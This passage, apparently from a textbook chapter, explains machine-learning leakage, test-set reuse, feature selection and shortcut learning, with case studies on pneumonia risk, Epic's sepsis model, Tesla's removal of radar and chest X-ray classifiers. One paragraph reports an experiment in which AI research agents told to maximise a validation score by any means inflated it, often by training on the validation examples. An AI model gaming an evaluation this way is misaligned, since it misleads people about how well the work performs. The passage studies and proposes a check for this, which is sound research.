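Choosing features using the whole data set is a form of leakage, which means developing a model with information that it will not or should not have when it operates. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguish eight kinds of leakage in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

| Kind of leakage | What happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers measure performance on the training data |
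| Joint preprocessing | They fill in missing values, or copy rare cases, before splitting the data |
| Joint feature selection | They use the test labels when choosing features |
| Duplicates | The same example appears in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The training data include events later than some test cases |
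| Dependent samples | Training and test examples come from the same person or unit |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the intended population, such as borderline cases of autism |

Sampling bias is leakage only in a loose sense, because no information passes from the test set into training. Someone who knows the task has to judge which features are illegitimate, because this depends on what will be available when the model makes a prediction. Some sepsis models, for example, use clinicians' actions as inputs.

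Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found such errors, including one that found pitfalls in all 62 radiology papers it examined. The first version of their paper counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The version published in 2023, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reduced this to 294. A list updated in May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page included 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals can't be used to estimate an overall rate, because the reviews were not a random sample of research. They are probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. In a case study on predicting civil wars, Kapoor and Narayanan found that whenever a paper claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old method, the result depended on leakage. The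 advantage disappeared when they corrected the errors.

*Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a November 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem in the field and lists premature feature selection and tuning on test results among its causes. It adds that most demonstrations of leakage come from methods research rather than prospective trials, so it is hard to tell how many flawed models have reached patients.

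### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Dependent samples are the kind of leakage most likely to affect an obstacle detector, because its data usually come from video. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical. If developers randomly assign 80% of frames to training and 20% to testing, a test frame from the middle of a video has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people when near-identical images of them were in its training data, and 12% of people who were not in that data. The random split will give a miss rate close to 1%, well within a 7% limit, whereas putting all of each person's frames in the same set will give a rate of about 12%.

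The same problem occurs with medical scans. If each patient has four scans and the developers split the scans at random in the same proportions, 99% of test scans will come from patients who also appear in the training data. The network can then score well by recognising the patient's anatomy instead of the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but used images of the same patients for training and testing.

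The remedy is to put all the data from one source in either the training set or the test set, as Borg and colleagues did with the frames of each SMIRK video. The developers have to decide what counts as a source. If they split by video, a person who appears in two videos can still end up in both sets, and if they split by person, the same street can appear in both. If the car must work in streets it has never visited, the test data should come from streets that are not in the training data.

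### Evidence that test sets survive reuse

The theory of adaptive reuse suggests that public machine-learning benchmarks should have become useless long ago, because researchers have tuned models on them for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

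Over-fitting to the test set would explain a drop in accuracy on new test data, but it would also predict that the newest models, which have been tuned the most, lose the most. Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of the models hardly changed, and that each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 on CIFAR-10). A method that predates deep networks lost 11.0 points on ImageNet, and the best network lost 10.7. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. Researchers are therefore mostly not to blame for over-fitting, but the drop would still concern a safety engineer, because the best model's error rate rose from 17% to 28% on images that people had collected specifically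 to match the old ones.

A new test set always differs a little from the old one, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this difficulty by studying 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, on which they see their scores only at the end. In contests scored by accuracy, the two scores usually agreed closely, even after as many as 35,000 submissions, and typically differed by less than one percentage point for the top entries. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data does harm.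 The disagreement may arise partly because contestants notice changes in rank, which chance alone can cause when many entries have nearly equal scores.

The mild effect has several compatible explanations. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point to the similarity of competing models, which reduces the effective number of candidates. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, argue that a test with many classes is harder to over-fit. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that successful strategies are short to describe and so can contain little information about particular test examples. They let AI research agents improve models on eight data sets, using only validation scores as feedback. These scores stayed close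 to the scores on hidden data. A second agent, given the training data and a description of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (a few dozen words), came within 5% of the first agent's performance or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

Pre-training is a possible gap in this evidence. A large model may already have been trained on the test data from the web, and restricting its feedback during the experiment cannot undo that. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely in their case because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but they accept that only data collected after the model's training would address the concern directly. A company that builds its detector on someone else's pre-trained network has the same problem with any public test set.

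### Why safety tests may be more vulnerable

The contests with reassuring results had large test sets. Of the 34 Kaggle contests scored by accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps between public and private scores than the rest. One of the five was not split randomly, and three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these five as cases of test over-fitting, because small sets also make scores noisy. They suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protecting against over-fitting. A test set of night-time wheelchair users will rarely come near that number, and measuring rare failures has its own sample-size requirements. An obstacle detector that decides only between "person" and "no person" also lacks the protection against over-fitting that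 many classes provide.

The tolerable error differs too. A bias of half a percentage point hardly matters in a contest where the winner is right 80% of the time, but it is five times the limit for SMIRK, which is allowed at most one false detection per thousand images.

Engineers also see much more of their tests than Kaggle contestants do. Developers of driving systems often keep a scenario suite, a fixed collection of recorded or simulated situations on which they test each new version of the software. When the car fails a scenario, they replay it, find the cause and change the system until it passes. Suppose a system fails in 5% of relevant situations, and a representative suite of 200 scenarios exposes ten failures. The engineers repair all ten, which also halves the failure rate on the road to 2.5%. The system now passes every scenario in the suite, but a fresh suite of 200 would expose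 about five failures. Developers can still use the old suite to check that repaired faults have not returned, but they can no longer use it to estimate the failure rate.

Bertran and colleagues created an extreme version of this situation. They gave their agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also made over-fitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Engineers who repair failures have the same access, though with better motives. The experiment also suggests checking for over-fitting by giving a fresh agent only the training data and a 128-token description of the method, then seeing whether it can match the validation score.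 The fresh agent failed to do so at all 38 checkpoints with inflated scores, and at only six of the other 64.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can safely reuse even when every choice they make depends on earlier results. The method draws on differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that changing any one person's data barely alters the probability of any answer. If no single test example noticeably affects the scores that developers see, they cannot fit their model to chance features of the test set.

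In the best-known version, developers submit a model to a program that has sole access to the test set. The program compares the model's training and test scores. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise, it returns the test score with noise added and counts this towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the team needs new test data. According to Mania and colleagues, noise of this kind allows quadratically more queries in the worst case than the ordinary method does.

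The noise makes each answer less precise. On a test set of 500 pedestrians, one person changes the miss rate by 0.2 percentage points. Noise ten times as large would hide that person's effect well, but it would shift each answer by two points on average, which is too much for checking a 7% limit. With 50,000 pedestrians, the same protection would shift each answer by only 0.02 points on average. Deep networks cause another difficulty, because a network that has memorised its training data will score so much better there than on the test set that almost every query uses up some of the budget. The team would have to compare test scores with scores on a separate validation set instead.

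A simpler scheme is to tell developers only whether a new model beats the previous best. Bertran and colleagues' agents did as well with this single bit of feedback as with full scores. With 5,000 test examples and at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the basic guarantee puts the measured error within 2.4 percentage points of the true risk at the first checkpoint and within 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper calculation roughly halves these margins when accuracy is high. Both schemes assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the test set. They also require that developers never see the test examples, but engineers who want to repair a missed pedestrian have to look at the recording.

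## How the choice of input features creates hazards

Even a test set that nobody has overused measures only how well a model performs with the inputs its developers chose. If an obstacle detector has no sensor that works in fog, and the test set contains no fog, the measured miss rate can be a fair estimate for clear weather, but the car can still hit someone in fog. People choose some of the features when they decide which sensors to fit to a car or which parts of a medical record to use, and algorithms often choose the rest.

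### Filter, wrapper and embedded selection

Developers have good reasons to drop inputs. Every sensor costs money and can break, and every extra input gives the training algorithm another way to fit noise. Textbooks sort the algorithms for choosing inputs into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter scores each input before any model exists and keeps the inputs with the highest scores. A common score is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the input $X_j$ reduces uncertainty about the correct answer $Y$:

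$$I(X_j; Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The score is zero when the input and the answer are independent. Many filters also subtract a penalty for overlap with the inputs already in the chosen set $S$, so that they don't keep two copies of the same information:

$$I(X_j; Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} I(X_j; X_i)$$

Filters are fast, but a filter that scores inputs one at a time can miss inputs that are informative only in combination. A pedestrian walking to the left is heading into the car's path if she starts to the right of it, and away from it if she starts to the left. If all four combinations of side and direction are equally common, neither input alone has any mutual information with the danger, although together they determine it.

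A wrapper trains the model itself on different sets of inputs and keeps the set with the lowest validation error. If $h_S$ is the model trained on the inputs in $S$, the objective is

$$\min_S \hat{R}_{\text{val}}(h_S)$$

Twenty inputs have more than a million possible subsets, so most wrappers add or remove one input at a time. A wrapper can detect useful combinations of inputs, but it risks over-fitting to the validation data because it uses them repeatedly.

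Embedded methods select inputs during training. The best-known example is the lasso, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient $w_j$:

$$\min_w \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the corresponding inputs have no effect on the output. A larger $\lambda$ removes more inputs.

### Inputs that matter only in rare cases

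These objectives are all averages over the development data, so an input that matters in very few cases has little influence on them. Suppose road workers carry radio beacons that a car can detect. A beacon is in range in one of every 10,000 images, and whenever one is, a person is ahead. At night, the beacon may be the only sign of that person.

If half the images contain a person, the beacon's mutual information with the correct answer is about 0.0001 bits. An input that agrees with the correct answer 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, has 0.0072 bits. A filter based on mutual information would score that input about 72 times higher than the beacon.

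Wrapper methods, which select features by comparing the validation performance of models trained on different subsets, do no better. A validation set of 10,000 images contains one image with a beacon on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. Removing the beacon feature would therefore typically add at most one mistake. That would be hard to detect, because at a 5% error rate the number of mistakes has a standard deviation of about 22.

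For the lasso, the arithmetic is simplest in a linear model whose loss is half the squared error. Let $r_i$ be the error that the model makes on example $i$ without the new input. The new input gets a coefficient other than zero only if

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\, r_i\right| > \lambda$$

The beacon's value $x_{ij}$ is 1 in one example out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest. If no error is larger than 1, the left side is at most 0.0001, and any larger $\lambda$ removes the beacon from the model, however reliable it is. Developers often rescale all inputs to the same variance first, which raises this maximum to about 0.01. A small enough $\lambda$ would then keep the beacon, but any $\lambda$ above about 0.01 would still remove it.

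Developers can give the rare images of roadworks more weight, if they have any. A more dependable protection is to keep every input that the hazard analysis relies on, even if automatic selection would remove it. Someone who knows roadworks has to choose those inputs, because the problem barely affects average performance.

### Redundant inputs

Selection can also remove an input that duplicates another in normal conditions but would still work when the other fails. For example, a detector might use a camera and a radar. In clear conditions, both sensors miss the same 2% of people, because parked vans hide them. In one of every 10,000 images, low sun blinds the camera, which then misses 60% of people, while the radar still misses 2%.

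| | Camera and radar | Camera alone |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in clear conditions | 2% | 2% |
| Miss rate in low sun | 2% | 60% |
| Average miss rate | 2% | 2.006% |

On a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, removing the radar would add about 0.5 missed pedestrians on average. If the developers collected no images in low sun, the measured benefit of the radar would be zero. A feature-selection filter that penalises overlap between inputs would be especially likely to remove the radar because it almost always agrees with the camera, even though this agreement is why it can take over from the camera.

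A model that keeps the radar as an input may still give it too little weight. Suppose a model estimates distance as a weighted average of the camera and radar readings, and the developers fit the weights in clear weather, when the camera is typically off by one metre and the radar by three. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weights are 0.9 for the camera and 0.1 for the radar. When glare makes the camera place a stopped lorry 50 metres too far away, the combined estimate is 45 metres too far, even if the radar is exactly right. To avoid this, the model needs training data in which the camera fails, or some other way to detect when to ignore the camera.

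### Four errors in choosing inputs

Four different mistakes can make a set of inputs unsafe. Each one is compatible with a good test score.

| Error | Example in a car | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a needed input | The car has no sensor that works in fog | A model recommends drug doses without data on kidney function |
| Using a proxy, an input that stands in for what really matters | The system treats a crosswalk as the sign that people may cross | The model treats past visits as a measure of illness, though patients with poor access to care make few visits |
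| Using an input whose value or meaning human intervention has changed | A junction looks safe because test drivers always took over there | A patient's blood pressure looks normal because drugs are keeping it up |
| Using an input that is late or absent in operation | The sun whites out the camera image | Staff enter a laboratory result hours after taking the blood |

These errors need different remedies. Developers can add a sensor for a missing input, or restrict the operational design domain so that the car never needs it. For a proxy, they can try to measure the underlying quantity directly. More data of the same kind will not fix the third error, because the new records will reflect the same interventions, so developers need to find out what people did in response to the input. For late inputs, they can replay old records so that the model receives each value only at the time staff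 entered it. Otherwise, if a database files a blood result under the time of the sample, the model receives the result several hours early, which is a form of leakage.

### The pneumonia and asthma case

The best-known example of human intervention distorting what a model learns comes from the mid-1990s, when researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, as about 10% do. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the project, recalls that neural networks were more accurate than the other methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a program that learned readable if-then rules. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

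The reason was one of the readable rules, which assigned a lower risk of dying from pneumonia to patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Using this pattern to send them home would have withdrawn the care that had kept them alive. The neural networks were trained on the same data and could easily have learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it off their parameters.

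Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, since doctors there treated asthma patients in the same way. In fact, as Caruana (2022) points out, the test set rewards a model for predicting such patterns. He adds that the model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs a different quantity:

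$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{usual care}) \quad \text{versus} \quad P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{treatment at home})$$

The data contain plenty of information about the first probability but, for asthma patients, very little about the second, because doctors sent few of these patients home.

Caruana and others returned to the old pneumonia data in work published in 2015. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

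$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

People can plot each curve to see how the input changes the predicted risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which summarises the work, reports that this model was as accurate as the best of the earlier neural networks. It had again learned the asthma pattern, and also that a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway each lowered the risk. Caruana also warns of sudden jumps in the curves at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human behaviour or policy rather than the disease.

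### Why deleting the asthma variable may not help

Developers who know about the asthma pattern can delete asthma from the inputs and retrain the model. One objection to this repair is that it leaves other patterns, such as the one involving chest pain, which developers would not know to look for in a model they can't read.

Deleting the asthma feature may not remove the asthma effect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have asthma. Under usual care, 6% of the asthma patients and 10% of the others die, but 20% of the asthma patients would die if doctors treated them at home. An inhaler prescription appears in the records of 80% of the asthma patients and 5% of the others, and makes no difference to the risk of death in either group.

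| Patient | Prediction with asthma as an input | Prediction after deleting asthma | Risk at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, inhaler prescription | 6% | 7.4% | 20% |
| Asthma, no prescription | 6% | 9.9% | 20% |

After retraining, the model uses the prescription as a proxy for asthma and still predicts a below-average risk for four out of five asthma patients. Deleting the prescription as well would give everyone a predicted risk of 9.6%, less than half the risk an asthma patient would face at home.

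With an additive model, it is better to leave asthma in during training and correct its curve afterwards. The prescription then tells the model nothing new, so its curve stays flat, and the asthma effect remains in one place where a doctor can find it and replace it. But the replacement value has to come from medical knowledge or a trial, since the figure of 20% appears nowhere in the training data. (Methods of causal feature selection look for inputs whose relation to the outcome stays the same when conditions such as treatment change.)

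### The Epic sepsis model

The researchers in the pneumonia study found the problem before the model reached any patients, but hospitals across the United States were already using a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records supplier, when outside researchers published their tests of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so an early warning could save lives. The first version of Epic's model was a penalised regression with the same fixed coefficients for every hospital. It repeatedly scored each patient from the health record, and a hospital could set the score that triggered an alert.

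Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Epic had reported AUROC values of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

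Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a hospital has to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of the sepsis patients. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it is calculated across all possible thresholds.

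A low AUROC alone does not show that a model's inputs were badly chosen. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) came closer to that question in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Doctors often suspect sepsis, take blood cultures and start antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria for the disease. These actions leave traces in the health record, so a model's score can rise because the doctor is already worried. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers counted all scores before patients met the criteria, but fell to 0.47 when they excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised the disease.

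In an extreme case, a sepsis model's only input might be whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. If doctors order them for 80% of sepsis patients before the formal criteria apply, and for 10% of other patients, the model's AUROC is 0.85, which looks excellent. Before doctors order antibiotics, however, the input is the same for every patient, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the model warns doctors only of what they already suspect.

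An AUROC of 0.47 can result from the evaluation method, even if the model did not rank patients backwards. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many evaluations use each patient's highest score. A patient without sepsis may have a whole week in which to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis may have only a few hours before treatment starts. That difference alone can push the AUROC below 0.5. The paper gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external results on Epic's first version, which reflects differences in measurement as well as between hospitals. Whichever explanation is right, the Michigan result is still poor evidence for an early warning system.

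Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients, using a widely accepted definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement on 0.63. But performance varied a lot between institutions and most alerts were still false, so the study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

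A model can have a high AUROC and still produce many false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. If 5% of patients have it, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest will produce about 180 alerts per 1,000 patients, and about 140 of those will be false. The second version also still uses the drugs staff have given and the procedures they have carried out as inputs. Whether these inputs reveal that a doctor suspects sepsis depends on which drugs and procedures they are. An AUROC of 0.9 is evidence of early warning only if it is calculated from scores produced before treatment began.

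### Tesla's move to cameras alone

For car makers, choosing inputs starts with choosing sensors. Cameras depend on light from other sources, whereas radar emits radio waves, lidar emits laser pulses, and both measure the reflections. For years, most developers of driverless cars used all three. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes how this helped Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. When dust from the vehicle in front obscured Stanley's camera and lidar, its radar could still detect metal obstacles.

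Tesla had already rejected lidar when it began to drop radar as well. From May 2021, its Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America had no radar, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). The company's general argument was that people drive with their eyes, and that engineers design roads, signs and traffic lights for human sight. Cost mattered too. Miller estimated that Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car in 2019, while the sensors and computers on a vehicle from its competitor Waymo may have cost more than $100,000. Cheaper equipment let Tesla put far more cars on the road and collect far more driving data.

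Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a reply to the head of Uber, according to Teslarati. He said this ambiguity increases risk, and that safety had improved when Tesla concentrated on cameras.

A simple calculation gives some support to the argument for removing the radar. Suppose a camera misses 2% of pedestrians and a radar misses 5%, each gives false detections in 0.1% of images, and their mistakes are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a person, the miss rate falls to 0.1%, but false detections double to 0.2%, twice the limit that Borg and colleagues set for SMIRK. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, false detections almost disappear, but the miss rate rises to 6.9%. A badly designed combination can therefore be worse than the camera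 alone. However, removing the radar ends the disagreement between the sensors without correcting the camera's mistakes, and the car loses a measurement that might have revealed them.

Waymo's chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, draws the opposite conclusion. He accepts that cameras alone may be enough to roughly match human drivers or to build a driver-assistance product. But in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he argues that with weak sensors, safety stops improving before it reaches the level a self-driving car needs, which is much better than a human driver's. He describes Waymo's sensors as complementary, "not backups to each other", because together they give a much better view than any one of them. Both companies are defending hardware they have already paid for, and neither argument is a measurement of crashes.

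### The investigation into poor visibility

A car that relies on cameras needs to detect when their images are too poor to rely on. Tesla introduced a degradation detection system for this purpose when it moved away from radar. The system is supposed to detect conditions such as glare and warn the driver, who must supervise Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), at all times.

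The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that killed a person and one that injured someone. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) sets out the findings so far. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar environments, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

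Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. The update would probably not have changed the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, so the agency believes the count may be too low for part of the period.

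The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before the regulator either closes a case or pushes for a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. Several of them concern the choice and treatment of inputs:

- NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the detection system contain.
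- It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections.
- It wants to know why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.
- It requests everything related to an internal Tesla document with the title "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

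Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The case still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall.

NHTSA's investigation is still open, and the agency has not concluded that the removal of radar caused any of the nine crashes. It defines the "alleged defect" as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. To show that removing radar caused crashes, investigators would need to compare crash rates with and without radar in similar conditions. The count of nine crashes doesn't show how many miles the cars drove in glare or fog without trouble. NHTSA has asked Tesla for mileage in each driving mode, and for any tests in poor visibility that the company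 ran before and after the change in 2021.

Older crashes are a further reason for caution. Miller describes two fatal collisions in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white lorries that their vision systems had failed to detect against a bright sky. Both cars also had radar, which Tesla later dropped, but it did not prevent the collisions.

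## Features that predict the answer only in the development data

The choice of sensors determines what information reaches a deep network, and training determines which parts of it the network uses. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below into new quantities, and the last layer turns a weighted sum of these into a score. Training sets all the weights together, so any pattern that helps to separate the labelled classes can become a feature. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. The developers choose the camera, images and labels, but they never list the features for a safety engineer to review.

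### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature has the same relation to the correct answer in every condition where the component must work. For an obstacle detector, the outline of a human body nearly meets this definition. The shadows of the twelve colleagues filmed in sunshine are a spurious feature because they disappear on an overcast day. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

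Unlike fitted noise, a shortcut can still predict the answer in fresh test data from the same source, because a thirteenth person filmed on the same sunny track also casts a shadow. Nested cross-validation and reusable holdouts don't help, because they protect against chance patterns, and people and shadows really do occur together where and when the developers collected their data.

### A cue that is right 95% of the time

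Suppose the detector can use two cues, the outline and the shadow, each of which indicates "person" or "no person", and the two answers are equally common. The outline is right 90% of the time in both the development data and operation. The shadow is right 95% of the time in the development data but only 50% of the time in operation, which is no better than chance. A learner limited to one cue will pick the shadow. It will score 95% on new test data from the same source but 50% in operation, whereas the outline would have scored 90% in both.

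A learner that uses both cues is no more accurate than one that uses only the shadow. If the cues make their mistakes independently in the development data, the outline gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer and the shadow gives odds of 19 to 1. The combined odds are 171 to 1 when the cues agree, and 19 to 9 in favour of the shadow's answer when they disagree. The learner therefore always follows the shadow, and its accuracy is again 95% in the test and 50% in use.

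Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, derive what this reliance adds to the squared error in operation. Split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, and let $\bar h(z_{\text{core}})$ be the model's output averaged over the spurious part. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z) - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h(z_{\text{core}}) - y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h(z) - \bar h(z_{\text{core}}))^2\big]$$

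where all the averages are over operational data. The second term measures how much the output varies with the spurious feature, and it is positive whenever the model relies on that feature. The formula assumes that in operation the spurious feature carries no information about the answer beyond what the core feature already provides.

The two cues satisfy this assumption if, in operation, a shadow appears with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. Each model in the table outputs the probability that a person is present, as justified by the development data. The correct answer is 1 if a person is present and 0 otherwise.

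| Cues used | Squared error in development | Squared error in operation | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Shadow only | 0.048 | 0.453 | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| Both | 0.036 | 0.262 | 0.149 | 0.113 |

The model with both cues has the lowest error in development, but in operation its error is nearly three times that of the outline alone. The shortcut adds the second term, 0.113, and also raises the first term above 0.090, because training with the shadow available gave the outline too little influence. When the outline indicates a person, the model's probability that a person is present, averaged over shadows, is only 66% instead of 90%.

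The assumption is strict. If the shadow were right only 30% of the time in operation, it would carry information in the wrong direction, and the error would exceed the sum of the two terms. Tanaka and colleagues point out that their own unstable features, taken as a whole, do not satisfy the assumption either, because these features mix spurious information with information that stays valid.

Their experiment changed the inputs without changing the correct answer. The task was to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical function, using 59 summary statistics of the function's values. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving the order does not affect them, but it does change 23 of the statistics. A model trained on all 59 had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on ordinary test functions, where 1 is perfect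 prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On stretched functions this fell to 0.23. A model trained on only the 36 stable statistics scored 0.45 on both, so it did better on stretched functions than the model trained on all 59, which had received the same 36. The evidence comes from 24 benchmark functions. When the team allowed for the choice of functions, the fall in the 59-statistic model's score remained clear, but the comparison between the two models became inconclusive.

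### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

Some of the best-known evidence of shortcuts in medicine comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the Indiana images for testing. The AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

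The internal figure was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the mixture's pneumonia images but only about 20% of those without pneumonia. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861.

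Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Obvious cues included the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, any one of about 36 regions, on average, was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would not have prevented the network from identifying it.

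To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the team built five artificial data sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

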